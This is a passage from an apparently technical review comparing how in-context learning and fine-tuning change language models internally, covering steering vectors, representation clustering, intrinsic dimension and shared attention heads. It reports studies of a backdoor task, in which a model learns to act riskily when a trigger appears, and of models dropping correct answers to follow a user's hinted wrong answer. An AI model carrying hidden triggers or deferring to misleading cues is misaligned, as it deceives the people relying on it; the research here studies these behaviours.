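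A fixed vector can still approximate a LoRA adapter. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts adapters into steering vectors by finding the vector with the smallest average squared error over a set of inputs. For one adapter on one matrix, that vector is the average of BAx, which equals BAμ, where μ is the mean input. The vector leaves out BAe, the part of the adapter's output that varies with the input, so how well it works depends on how much that part mattered.

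### Replacing an adapter with one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that some real adapters come close to adding a single direction. They studied a surprising effect of fine-tuning, in which a model learns something that its training examples imply but never state. They used Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier work:

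- In the risk task, the model learns to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, without labels that indicate which is which. The test is whether it then describes itself as risky or cautious.
- In the backdoor task, it learns to choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger, and the test is whether it reports having such a trigger.
- In the location task, it learns the distances and directions between known cities and one with a codename, such as "City 12345". The test asks which city this is and for other facts about it.
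- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and has to describe the function in words or code.

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs in all layers or in only one. An adapter in a single layer was often enough. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 15 for the location task with Tokyo as the hidden city, and 2 for the function 3x + 2. So training one layer far below the output can be enough, even though activations generally change most near the top.

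They next recorded BAx, the vector that a single-layer adapter adds, at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. This gave 40 vectors for each adapter, and they computed the cosine for all 780 pairs. Outside the backdoor task, the absolute value of the cosine was almost always close to 1. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in many directions, but after training, these added vectors along practically a single line, even for text unrelated to the task.

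Cosine similarity ignores length, and Wang and colleagues took its absolute value, so this test can't distinguish a constant vector from one that changes in length or reverses direction. They therefore extracted the common direction from the adapters' outputs, gave it an average length and added it to the model in place of the adapter. On the function task, the extracted vectors reproduced much of the adapters' effect in early layers, but were less reliable and generalised less well. The variation in the adapters' outputs may have been useful, or the extraction may have been imperfect.

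Wang and colleagues got better results by freezing the model and training only one vector from scratch, which they added to the output of one MLP. These vectors matched or beat the LoRA adapters on the tests, except on the backdoor task. They argue that the model already has representations of concepts such as risk or Tokyo, along with circuits that use them, so training only has to push the activations towards the right representation for all the related abilities to follow. The risk task offers some direct support. When they converted the vector for safe behaviour into scores over the vocabulary, the top tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks had no such clear meaning.

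Wang and colleagues chose where to add the trained vectors, so the vectors' effect wasn't completely independent of the input. On the risk and backdoor tasks, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer. On the function and location tasks, they added it only at the codename, so they added nothing when the codename was absent. By choosing the position by hand, they set a condition that an adapter would otherwise have to learn.

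In the backdoor task, adding a fixed vector v at the last token produced the right choices on nearly all new examples of the same kind, even though the model must behave differently depending on the trigger. Attention can explain how a fixed vector has a conditional effect. Ignoring normalisation, adding v to an activation h changes a head's query vector from W_Qh to W_Qh + W_Qv, which changes its match score with an earlier token's key k by k·(W_Qv). If this change is large only for the trigger's key, v makes the head attend to the trigger when it is there and has little effect when it isn't. As preliminary support for this, Wang and colleagues found that the trigger stopped working when they restored the original query vectors at the last token in all the layers. But the model failed the actual test, which was to report the backdoor, with both the vectors and the adapters, so this task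 doesn't show that a vector can reproduce that kind of generalisation.

On the function and location tasks, adapters in all layers learned almost nothing that carried over to the test, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The main finding, that adapters act like steering vectors, is therefore limited to single-layer adapters, whereas developers usually train many layers at once. Pushing the model towards one concept also helps on these tasks. An adapter that has to improve several steps of a computation, as in entity tracking, might not reduce to one direction.

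When Wang and colleagues trained on the same function with different random seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename, although adding that vector also worked well in early layers. Low cosine similarity between the shift from a prompt and the shift from fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the two work differently, since two fine-tuning runs on the same data can also produce dissimilar vectors.

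## The same task learned both ways, compared layer by layer

Besides comparing the directions of individual shifts, researchers have compared how prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model arrange many queries at each layer. For example, if the activations for all the questions whose answer is "B" are close together at a layer, that layer's activations are organised by answer. The two versions arrange queries differently, but some of the differences may come from how the researchers chose the demonstrations or how long they trained the fine-tuned version.

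### Sorting exam questions

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers each question with A, B, C or D. They used up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in all. Each model answered the questions without demonstrations, then with one, two or five, and then without demonstrations again after LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 to 1,500 other questions. They aimed to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy to its accuracy with five demonstrations before fine-tuning, so that a difference in accuracy wouldn't explain a difference in activations.

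At each layer, they recorded the activation at the answer position for every question and searched these points for clusters. Their method estimates how densely the points are packed around each one:

ρ = k / (N·V)

N is the number of points, and V is the volume of a ball centred on a point and extending to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. A cluster is a peak in this density and the points around it. If the density barely dips between two peaks, the method treats the dip as sampling noise and merges them. The researcher therefore doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance.

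To find out what the clusters represent, Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. This takes every pair of questions and checks whether the clusters agree with a known grouping, such as the 57 subjects. They agree on a pair if both put the two questions together or both keep them apart. If A is the number of pairs on which they agree, M the number of all pairs, and E the agreement expected by chance, then

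ARI = (A − E) / (M − E)

A perfect match scores 1 and a random clustering scores about 0. Splitting one subject into several clusters or mixing several subjects in one cluster lowers the score.

In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the arrangement changed abruptly near layer 17. Whether or not the model was fine-tuned, the lower half had 60 to 70 clusters when the prompt included demonstrations and fewer than 40 when it didn't. The layers above the transition had 10 to 20. The lower clusters corresponded to subjects, and the upper ones corresponded to answers, if they corresponded to anything.

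| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, question alone | 62.1% | 55.9% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, five demonstrations | 65.1% | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 59.9% | 79.0% |
| Highest match with subjects, five demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Match with answers in later layers, five demonstrations | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Match with answers in later layers, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.20 | about 0.45 |

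Without demonstrations, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 in all of these models. With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B had 77 clusters at layer 4, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Related subjects were also close together, such as medicine and biology, or statistics and computer science. The fine-tuned version's clusters were much more mixed, and its highest match with subjects was about the same as the base model's.

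### Where the subject clusters come from

Doimo and colleagues conclude that relevant demonstrations help a model identify the subject of a question earlier and more accurately, but the way they built the prompts may explain most of the effect. An example prompt in their slides begins with a statement that the multiple-choice questions are about abstract algebra, then gives two solved algebra questions before the one the model has to answer. The demonstrations came from a part of MMLU that has only five questions per subject. With five demonstrations, all the algebra prompts would contain the same five solved questions, though not necessarily in the same order.

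Two algebra prompts then share most of their text, while an algebra prompt and a law prompt share almost none. Attention heads at the answer position can pick up this difference by gathering vocabulary from the whole prompt, without learning anything about how to answer. The depth of the clusters fits this explanation. They matched subjects best at layer 3 or 4, whereas Gao and Gao found that the heads copying each demonstration's class to its label begin at layer 10 in a model of similar depth.

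The match also rose with the number of demonstrations, as it would if shared text were the cause. The fine-tuned model was given only the question, so this part of the comparison varies both the way of learning and whether the prompt includes several hundred extra words about the subject.

Shared text doesn't explain all of the clustering, because related subjects lay close together even in the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions. Questions about medicine and biology use similar words, so the models could place them near each other without any demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from other collections, and the clusters again matched the subjects with a score above 0.8. A better test would use demonstrations from randomly chosen subjects, or also give the fine-tuned model the matched demonstrations. They report neither, so the subject clusters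 are weak evidence that in-context learning reorganises the lower layers in a way that fine-tuning doesn't.

### Sharper answers after fine-tuning

The difference in the upper layers is harder to attribute to the prompt's text. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and a single answer letter dominated each cluster. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the model was just as accurate as the fine-tuned one, but one cluster with mixed answer letters held about 70% of the questions in the last layers.

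Doimo and colleagues say in one place that they compared these clusters with the benchmark's answers, and in another that they compared them with the model's predicted letters. If they used the benchmark's answers, the score of 0.25 is nearly as high as it could be. A model that gets 65% of questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the other letters would score about 0.28 even if its clusters matched its chosen letters exactly.

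The prompted model's activations may contain the answer even when its score is low. The model chooses between B and C according to which side of a boundary the final activation falls on. If thousands of activations lay just on the correct side of the boundary for their answers, the model would answer correctly, but the activations would form a single cluster. Activations far from the boundary on both sides would form two. Doimo and colleagues point out that clusters become more distinct as a model becomes more confident, so fine-tuning may have produced clearer clusters by making the model more certain of the same answers.

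Long training tends to increase confidence, and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had trained for six passes through its data. It answered 94.8% of the training questions correctly but only 64.8% of the test questions, so it had memorised many of the training answers. The sharpness of the clusters may therefore depend on when training stopped.

In-context learning doesn't always produce diffuse clusters. In Llama-3-70B, demonstrations alone produced five large clusters, four of which were each more than 90% one answer letter. Without demonstrations, the model's match with answers fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in the later layers, although its accuracy was only 3.5 percentage points lower than with five demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce more similar activations as models become larger and more accurate. Their data can't separate the effects of size and accuracy, because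 the largest Llama-3 model was also the most accurate.

They also measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer by counting how many of a question's nearest neighbours stayed the same. In Llama-3-8B, the proportion that stayed the same fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17, which is consistent with the larger changes Billa found near the output.

One drawback of using MMLU to study learning is that the models could already do it. Llama-3-8B answered 62.1% of the questions correctly without any examples, and each method added about 3 percentage points. These measurements therefore mostly compare how the models express knowledge from pretraining under different conditions.

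### A rule the model has to learn

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each label is one of two nonsense words, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line divides the square grid of 10,000 possible pairs into the two classes, and the angle of the line sets the rule. At 0° or 90°, only one of the numbers matters. At 45°, the label depends on which number is larger, and at 30° it depends on a less familiar combination of the two.

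They gave the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B the same examples in the same order, using between 1 and 200 examples of each class. For each number of examples, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, then tested both versions on all 10,000 pairs. Accuracy rose at a similar rate and reached a similar level with both methods, and both versions labelled nearly all the training examples correctly. The fine-tuned model was consistently more confident.

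The two versions made different mistakes, however. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse the label of any example that shared a number with the query. If the pair (23, 71) was labelled "Baz", the model favoured "Baz" for other pairs that began with 23 or ended with 71, which produced stripes along the rows and columns of the grid. It also tended to divide the grid along the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger.

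These tendencies, or inductive biases, affected how well the model learned different rules. Across 20 sets of examples for each angle, prompting worked better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at the angles in between. When Confavreux and colleagues fitted a straight line to the prompted model's answers, the line was too steep for the 30° rule and too shallow for the 60° rule, so both lines were closer to the diagonal than the correct ones. The fine-tuned model also did better at the same three angles, but its answers shifted less toward the diagonal.

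The stripes suggest a lookup, but a gradient step could also produce them. Each number is a single token, so an attention head could match the 23 in the query with an earlier 23 and copy the label that followed. The regression formula for a gradient step, Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), also weights labels by similarity to the query. If the model treats every number as a separate symbol, that similarity depends on how many numbers the example and the query share. Confavreux and colleagues argue that the model infers the task using assumptions from pretraining rather than carrying out literal gradient descent. The pull towards the diagonal does suggest that pretraining had already taught the model to compare numbers. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent, since a gradient step on pretrained features would also favour rules that those features make easy.

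### When the order becomes the rule

The order of the demonstrations could change what the prompted model learned. When the examples strictly alternated between "Baz" and "Rud", the model continued the pattern regardless of the numbers. The last label was "Rud", so it answered "Baz" to every query, even for pairs that the prompt had labelled "Rud". This happened with all 10 sets of examples. Longer patterns, such as one that repeated every eight labels, had little or no effect on accuracy.

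Shen and colleagues had already found that reordering demonstrations changes a model's outputs more than reordering fine-tuning data does. The alternating prompts suggest one possible reason, which is that a model trained to predict text can continue the pattern in the order of the labels instead of following the rule that connects numbers to labels. The fine-tuned model receives only the query, so it has no label pattern to continue.

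### Activations that collapse by label

Confavreux and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer position after every layer for all 10,000 pairs, then computed the cosine similarity between every two activations. They used 200 examples per class, where both versions had similar accuracy.

In the early layers, the two versions looked alike. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had gathered around two opposite directions, one for each label. This label collapse is the study's main result. In the prompted model, pairs with the same label could still have quite different activations at every layer.

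This difference is unlikely to come from the text of the demonstrations, though that text may explain the subject clusters in MMLU. Here, all the queries followed the same 400 demonstrations, so the variety among the prompted activations had to come from the queries. A long prompt could still change how strongly the activations reflect the query, because attention is split between the demonstrations and the query. But that would tend to make the activations more alike, and Confavreux and colleagues found the opposite.

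The prompted activations showed one sign of the demonstrations. Queries that also appeared in the prompt had more similar activations than new queries did, regardless of label. The model apparently represented whether it had already seen a pair, as well as the pair's label. The similarity appeared with both 10 and 200 examples per class and didn't depend on the example's position in the prompt.

Cosine similarity alone can't establish Confavreux and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning suppresses features that are irrelevant to the task. Consider a hypothetical model whose activations have three coordinates, the first representing the label and the other two representing the numbers. When the model is prompted, two "Baz" queries have activations (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.08. A "Rud" query at (−0.3, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.83 with the first "Baz" query, so the activations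 seem to be organised by number. If fine-tuning multiplies only the first coordinate by ten, the two "Baz" queries have a cosine of 0.9, and the "Rud" query has a cosine of −0.8 with the first of them. The activations now seem to be organised by label, but they contain the same information about the numbers. Training a probe to recover the numbers from the fine-tuned activations would show whether the model had discarded them.

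The training loss gives a reason to expect this kind of amplification. If h is the final activation and u is the output vector for a word, the model's preference for one label over the other is

(u_Baz − u_Rud)·h

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as this preference grows, even after the model labels every example correctly, so further training can reduce the loss by making the activations differ more along the direction u_Baz − u_Rud. Prompting has no equivalent of this continued training.

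Confavreux and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the collapse depended on the training method. In the first, they froze the output matrix, which contains u_Baz and u_Rud. The collapse still occurred, so it doesn't require the output vectors to change. In the second, they used LoRA instead of training all the weights. This reduced the collapse, but the pattern of similarities was still much closer to the pattern from ordinary fine-tuning than to the one from prompting.

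Confavreux and colleagues also followed the activations during training. The collapse developed as accuracy improved, so it isn't only a result of training for too long. But it generally kept growing after accuracy levelled off, so training duration affects its size. The comparison might be fairer if training stopped when the fine-tuned model was only as confident as the prompted one. They acknowledge that they haven't fully explored early stopping or methods that penalise large weight changes, either of which might limit the collapse.

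The main result also held in Qwen3-8B, which showed label collapse after fine-tuning but not with a prompt, and LoRA again weakened the collapse. Prompted Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed the same stripes and the same preference for the diagonal. Several newer or larger models learned the task less well than Llama-3-8B, so these biases don't simply disappear as models improve. Prompted versions of Llama-3-8B showed weaker forms of both biases when adjectives ordered from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers. A task with a non-linear boundary produced broadly similar results, although the angle mattered less.

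Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from few examples, though in their own task the two versions were about equally accurate on new pairs. They also note that their evidence is correlational, because they didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the collapse causes the fine-tuned model's weaker preference for the diagonal, or whether the retained input structure causes the prompted model's stripes.

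The two studies largely agree about the upper layers. In both, fine-tuning organised the activations by answer more strongly than a prompt did in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mismatch in activations that Mishra and colleagues measured is consistent with this. Given the Llama-3-70B results, the difference may not be as large in bigger models.

### Conflicting measurements of intrinsic dimension

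Measurements of another property of the same activations, their intrinsic dimension, contradict each other. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but an ant on it can move in only two independent directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, but those for one task may vary in only 10 or 20 directions.

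Doimo and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension peaked at about layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The peak was 14 with the question alone, 16.5 with five demonstrations and 21 after fine-tuning. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found the opposite order when they averaged over the layers of four models (7 to 13 billion parameters) and over eight tasks, including MMLU. The average dimension was about 13 higher with five demonstrations than after fine-tuning, which left it within 1 of its zero-shot value. Janapati and Ji note the contradiction but don't explain it.

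Both groups estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so in a space of high dimension a small increase in distance takes in many more neighbours. Janapati and Ji used an estimator called TwoNN, which divides the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If μ is this ratio, then

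P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

The median ratio is 1.41 for points on a two-dimensional sheet and 1.035 for points in 20 dimensions. The estimator finds the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios.

Doimo and colleagues used Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN that compares the distances to a point's k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours. With k = 1, it uses the same ratio as TwoNN. They chose k = 16, which compares the 16th neighbour with the 32nd. A dimension of 21 means that the 32nd neighbour is typically about 3.4% farther away than the 16th, and a dimension of 16.5 means about 4.3%. Small changes in how the points are spaced can therefore noticeably change the estimate.

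| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compared | 16th and 32nd | 1st and 2nd |
| Figures below come from | Peak layer, Llama-3-8B on MMLU | Average over layers, four models, eight tasks |
| Demonstrations | From the same subject as the question | Random sample for each query |
| LoRA training | 6 passes through 1,439 examples | 4 passes through 1,000 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
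| Change with five demonstrations | +2.5 | +13 |
| Change after fine-tuning | +7 | +0.6 |

Neither the choice of layers nor the choice of models and tasks resolves the conflict. Janapati and Ji report that prompts with five or more demonstrations gave higher values across all layers, including those where Doimo and colleagues found the peak. Janapati and Ji also found a higher dimension in context for Llama-3-8B on MMLU.

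The estimators could matter more. When Doimo and colleagues varied k in Llama-3-8B, the estimate rose, stabilised for k between 8 and 16, and then fell, so an estimate from the two closest neighbours can differ from one at k = 16. Doimo and colleagues also measured activations after the normalisation step at the start of each layer, which changes the distances between points. Neither difference obviously favours one method of learning, but either could affect prompted and fine-tuned activations by different amounts. Applying both estimators to the same activations would settle this part of the disagreement.

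The choice of demonstrations probably matters too, because it affects only the prompted models. In Janapati and Ji's experiment, each query followed its own random selection of demonstrations, so two activations could differ because of the demonstrations as well as the queries. This extra variation would tend to raise the intrinsic dimension whether or not the model had learned anything. In the MMLU prompts of Doimo and colleagues, questions on the same subject seem to have shared all five demonstrations. Since the activations clustered by subject in the lower half of the model, most of a question's nearest neighbours there would have had the same demonstrations, leaving less of this variation to measure.

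The dimension stopped rising once a prompt had about five to ten demonstrations. To find out why, Janapati and Ji repeated some experiments with enough examples that no demonstration appeared in front of more than one query. The dimension still levelled off, so reusing demonstrations doesn't explain the plateau. The test doesn't measure how much the variety of demonstrations contributes to the dimension, since that would require using the same ones for every query.

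The plateau also shows that a longer prompt doesn't automatically raise the dimension of the activations. Prompts with 20 demonstrations were much longer than those with 5, but their activations had a similar or lower dimension. Janapati and Ji suggest that more demonstrations make the task clearer, so activations for different queries become more alike. Length could still contribute to the increase from zero to five demonstrations, because neither study included a control prompt with the same amount of irrelevant text.

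Training duration is the most likely cause of the difference in the fine-tuning results. Janapati and Ji found that the dimension sometimes fell early in training but generally rose later. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the average over layers rose from about 17 to about 24 during 15 passes through the data. In their main comparison, they stopped after four passes because the models tended to overfit after that. Doimo and colleagues trained for longer, on more examples and at twice the learning rate, so their model was probably further into the period when the dimension rises.

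Longer training alone probably wouldn't reverse Janapati and Ji's result. With five demonstrations, the same model reached an average of about 28 on MMLU, still above the value after 15 passes. The choice of demonstrations or the estimator probably also contributes to the difference. Until someone varies these separately, neither result supports a general claim that prompts or fine-tuning produce higher-dimensional activations.

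A high intrinsic dimension after fine-tuning wouldn't contradict label collapse. TwoNN and Gride estimate dimension from ratios of distances, so shrinking a cluster to a tenth of its size leaves the estimate unchanged as long as each point's nearest neighbours stay within the cluster. Activations can gather tightly around two opposite directions and still vary in 20 dimensions within each group. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't track performance closely. In Janapati and Ji's comparison, the fine-tuned models had about the same intrinsic dimension as the zero-shot models but the highest average accuracy on all eight tasks. On SST2, they reached 94.4%, compared with 80.7% for in-context learning with five demonstrations.

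## Whether prompts and training use the same attention heads

Prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model can organise their activations differently and still rely on the same attention heads. Fine-tuning often strengthens heads that the pretrained model already uses, and a prompt can act only through existing heads, so the two methods might use the same ones.

To show that prompts and training use the same heads, researchers would have to show that those heads are causally necessary both in in-context learning and after fine-tuning, and that an intervention developed in one condition works in the other. For example, they could find the heads that matter in a fine-tuned model, then disable them in the base model while it answers from demonstrations. Disabling random heads from the same layers should have little effect in either condition.

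Even then, the two methods might share only a late step. Some component has to raise the score of "B" however the model arrives at that answer, so the heads that do this could matter in both methods even if the earlier steps were entirely different.

### Following a misleading cue

The most direct comparison concerns models' tendency to give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with the sentence "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced the heads behind this behaviour, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. They call the hint a cue, and they count a question as a flip if the model answers it correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

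The experiments used four main kinds of cue: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a demonstration that gives the same question the wrong label. To find the heads, each head's output was replaced with its output on the same question without the cue, and the test was how many of the answers changed by the cue became correct again.

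In three instruction-tuned models, replacing the best eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of flips, while replacing random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads also reversed flips caused by kinds of cue that were not used to select them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads selected on the other three cues reversed 93% of the flips caused by wrongly labelled demonstrations. Copying a label from a demonstration and agreeing with a user therefore seem to depend on largely the same heads.

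The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already followed cues when it read the questions as plain text, changing its answer on 77% of those it could answer. In chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, it answered only 3% of questions correctly without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. Gupta and colleagues then made it follow cues in chat format in two ways. The first was to train LoRA adapters for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The second was to put eight generic dialogue turns before the question, without changing the weights.

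The dialogue turns raised the rate at which the model chose the cued option on cued questions from 0.22 to 0.69. Training raised it to between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the training sample. The rate was 0.80 for a version that its developers had trained on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code gave rates of 0.81 to 0.91.

These scores include questions that the model couldn't answer correctly even without a cue. With the dialogue turns and no cue, it got only 32% right. A fairer comparison uses 383 questions that Gupta and colleagues chose without regard to any model's answers, and measures how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option. The increase was 0.06 in the base model, 0.14 with the dialogue turns and 0.47 after training on 200 examples, so the prompt had a much weaker effect than training.

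The dialogue turns also raised the cue's effect only when they were formatted with chat roles. When the same eight texts appeared as question-answer pairs without chat roles, the cue's effect was 0.04, no higher than with nothing in front of the question. Among 41 questions that the model answered correctly after either version of the texts, the cue flipped 19 answers with the chat roles and none without them.

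### The same heads in both conditions

Gupta and colleagues sort the important heads into two groups. From the answer position, readers attend most strongly to the letter of the cued option. Writers usually attend most strongly to something else, but replacing their outputs reverses many flips. (Gao and Gao use the same two names for different groups of heads.) Replacing heads in the trained and prompted versions of the Llama base model gave these results:

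| | After 200 generic examples | With eight dialogue turns | With three multiple-choice examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips tested | 147–184 in each of three runs | 122 | 186 |
| Heads replaced | Best eight from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three readers, three writers | Three readers, three writers |
| Flips reversed | 54–73% | 53% | 60% |
| Reversed by the readers alone | At most 4% | 2% | 3% |
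| Reversed by random heads | At most 3% | At most 7% | At most 7% |

All these heads were selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained separately from the same base model. They had large effects in two other conditions, which is good evidence that the conditions have something in common.

The comparison isn't exact, however, because Gupta and colleagues replaced different sets of heads in the two conditions. Only one of the three readers belongs to the set of eight. Each version also flipped on different questions. Those questions came from a pool on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself flips, including some that had been used to select the heads. The pool may therefore favour these heads in both conditions. Replacing the same eight heads on the same questions would be a better test.

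Most of the effect in the prompted model came from the writer heads. Replacing only these heads reversed 48% of flips when the prompt contained dialogue turns and 54% when it contained multiple-choice examples, nearly as many as replacing all six heads. Replacing only the reader heads had almost no effect with either prompt.

A prompted model and a trained one may share writers without sharing the earlier heads that feed them. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, an instruction-tuned model. Replacing three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the writers' outputs were kept at their cued values, so the readers act through the writers. But replacing three random heads from the same layers also reversed 10 flips, and only 3 when the writers' outputs were kept at those values. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, and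 the two models could supply those signals by different routes.

### Where training makes its change

Training does not seem to have built cue-following into these six heads, because restoring their original query and output weights did not remove it. When Gupta and colleagues copied those weights from the base model into the version trained on 939,000 examples, its score was 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 before. Copying trained weights into the base model had a large effect when they came from lower layers. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 raised the base model's score from 0.21 to 0.57, and all of layers 0 to 11 raised it to 0.90.

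So training seems to change the heads' behaviour mostly by changing the input they receive from lower layers. A prompt can change a head's behaviour only through that input, which makes it more plausible that the two methods use the same heads. But the weight copies don't cover everything, so training may also have changed these heads in ways the test missed.

Another experiment reduced each method to a single vector. Gupta and colleagues computed a training vector on questions without cues by subtracting the base model's average activation at the answer position from that of the version trained on 939,000 examples. They made a prompt vector from the base model with and without the eight dialogue turns. Adding the training vector to the base model at layer 12 gave a score of 0.87 on 120 held-out questions. The prompt vector gave 0.62 at layer 14, and a random vector gave about 0.17, roughly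 the base model's score.

The training and prompt vectors had cosines of 0.64 and 0.72 at the two layers tested, far above the values near 0.2 in the debate over hidden gradient steps, but these high cosines are weak evidence that the vectors do the same thing. Gupta and colleagues also computed a training vector from prompts that weren't multiple-choice questions. Its cosines with the original training vector were about as high (0.70 and 0.68), yet adding it gave a score of only 0.28. The original training vector also doesn't come from the runs with 200 examples, so it isn't evidence that those runs made the same change.

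This experiment inserted both vectors into the untrained base model, so it shows that each can produce the behaviour there. It doesn't test whether the trained model depends on the prompt's direction. A more direct test of whether prompting and training share that direction would be to remove it from the trained model and check whether the model stops following cues.

Later training can also affect attention in the layers just below these heads. In the open models Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the last stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after that stage, in the six layers below the readers. This moved the cue's effect in each version 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. In Tulu, swapping some random sets of layers had a similar effect, but those sets included the layer with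 the main writer. Random sets without that layer moved the effect by less than 30%.

The shared heads may be specific to multiple-choice answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered open trivia questions, replacing these heads reversed only 4 of 56 flips, one more than replacing the best random set of heads did. The main experiment also provides little evidence about learning a new task, because the base model could already follow cues in plain text, and both the dialogue turns and the training let it do so in another format.

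### Demonstrations that strengthen existing heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied a task that depends more directly on demonstrations. Each demonstration has three arbitrary words. Under one rule the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", and under the other it repeats the second, as in "lamp river river". The query gives two new words and the model has to supply the third, with only the demonstrations to indicate which rule applies.

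Earlier work had found three groups of heads that handle this task. Symbolic abstraction heads represent the words in the demonstrations by their place in the pattern. Symbolic induction heads predict which place comes next, and retrieval heads find the word in that place. Wessel measured how these heads change as the prompt grows from one demonstration to ten. Over that range, Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on the repeat-the-first rule rose from 17% to 99%.

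The most important heads stayed largely the same. Each time the number of demonstrations increased, at least four of the top five symbolic induction heads and four of the top five retrieval heads remained in the top five. Their measured effects increased by as much as eightfold. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The ranking was less stable in Qwen3-4B, where only one of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, although much of this instability came from leading heads swapping ranks.

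Wessel then saved the heads' outputs from prompts with ten demonstrations and inserted them into shorter prompts. In Gemma, this produced the following accuracies on the repeat-the-first rule:

| Outputs inserted | One demonstration | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 18% |
| All available groups | 88% | 56% |

The abstraction heads act at the third word of a demonstration, so their outputs can't be inserted into a prompt without demonstrations. Replacing random heads in the prompt without demonstrations gave less than 1%. The same two-word query produced different answers depending on which rule the saved outputs came from.

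The long and short prompts in these tests shared some words, so the retrieval heads' outputs could have contained the answer itself. Wessel checked this by using long prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different words, and inserting only the symbolic induction heads' outputs. In Llama, accuracy on the repeat-the-first rule with one demonstration was 83% whether or not the prompts shared words, so these heads must carry the rule itself. In Gemma and Qwen, about half to three-quarters of the effect remained when the words differed, so the heads' outputs appear to mix the rule with details of the words.

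Wessel built a function vector from the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma and added it, at 25 times its original size, to prompts without demonstrations. Accuracy rose to 86%. It fell to 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads, but only to 65% when Wessel disabled the symbolic induction heads instead. The vector thus replaced most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. A random vector of the same size gave 0.5% accuracy, although enlarging a vector this much may push the model outside its normal range.

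Wessel concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit that is already in the weights. Since a prompt can't create new heads, the more informative finding is that the model keeps using the same ones as it becomes more accurate. Training with 200 chat examples had a comparable effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Wessel didn't fine-tune any models, so it remains untested whether training on these rules would strengthen the same heads.

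### Different heads for an arithmetic shortcut

An older experiment suggests the opposite. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, gave models problems that contain a shortcut. In 3×(1+2) − (2−2)×(4+1), for instance, the second term is zero, so the model can ignore it. They proposed that demonstrations change a model's method more thoroughly than fine-tuning does, an idea they call circuit shift.

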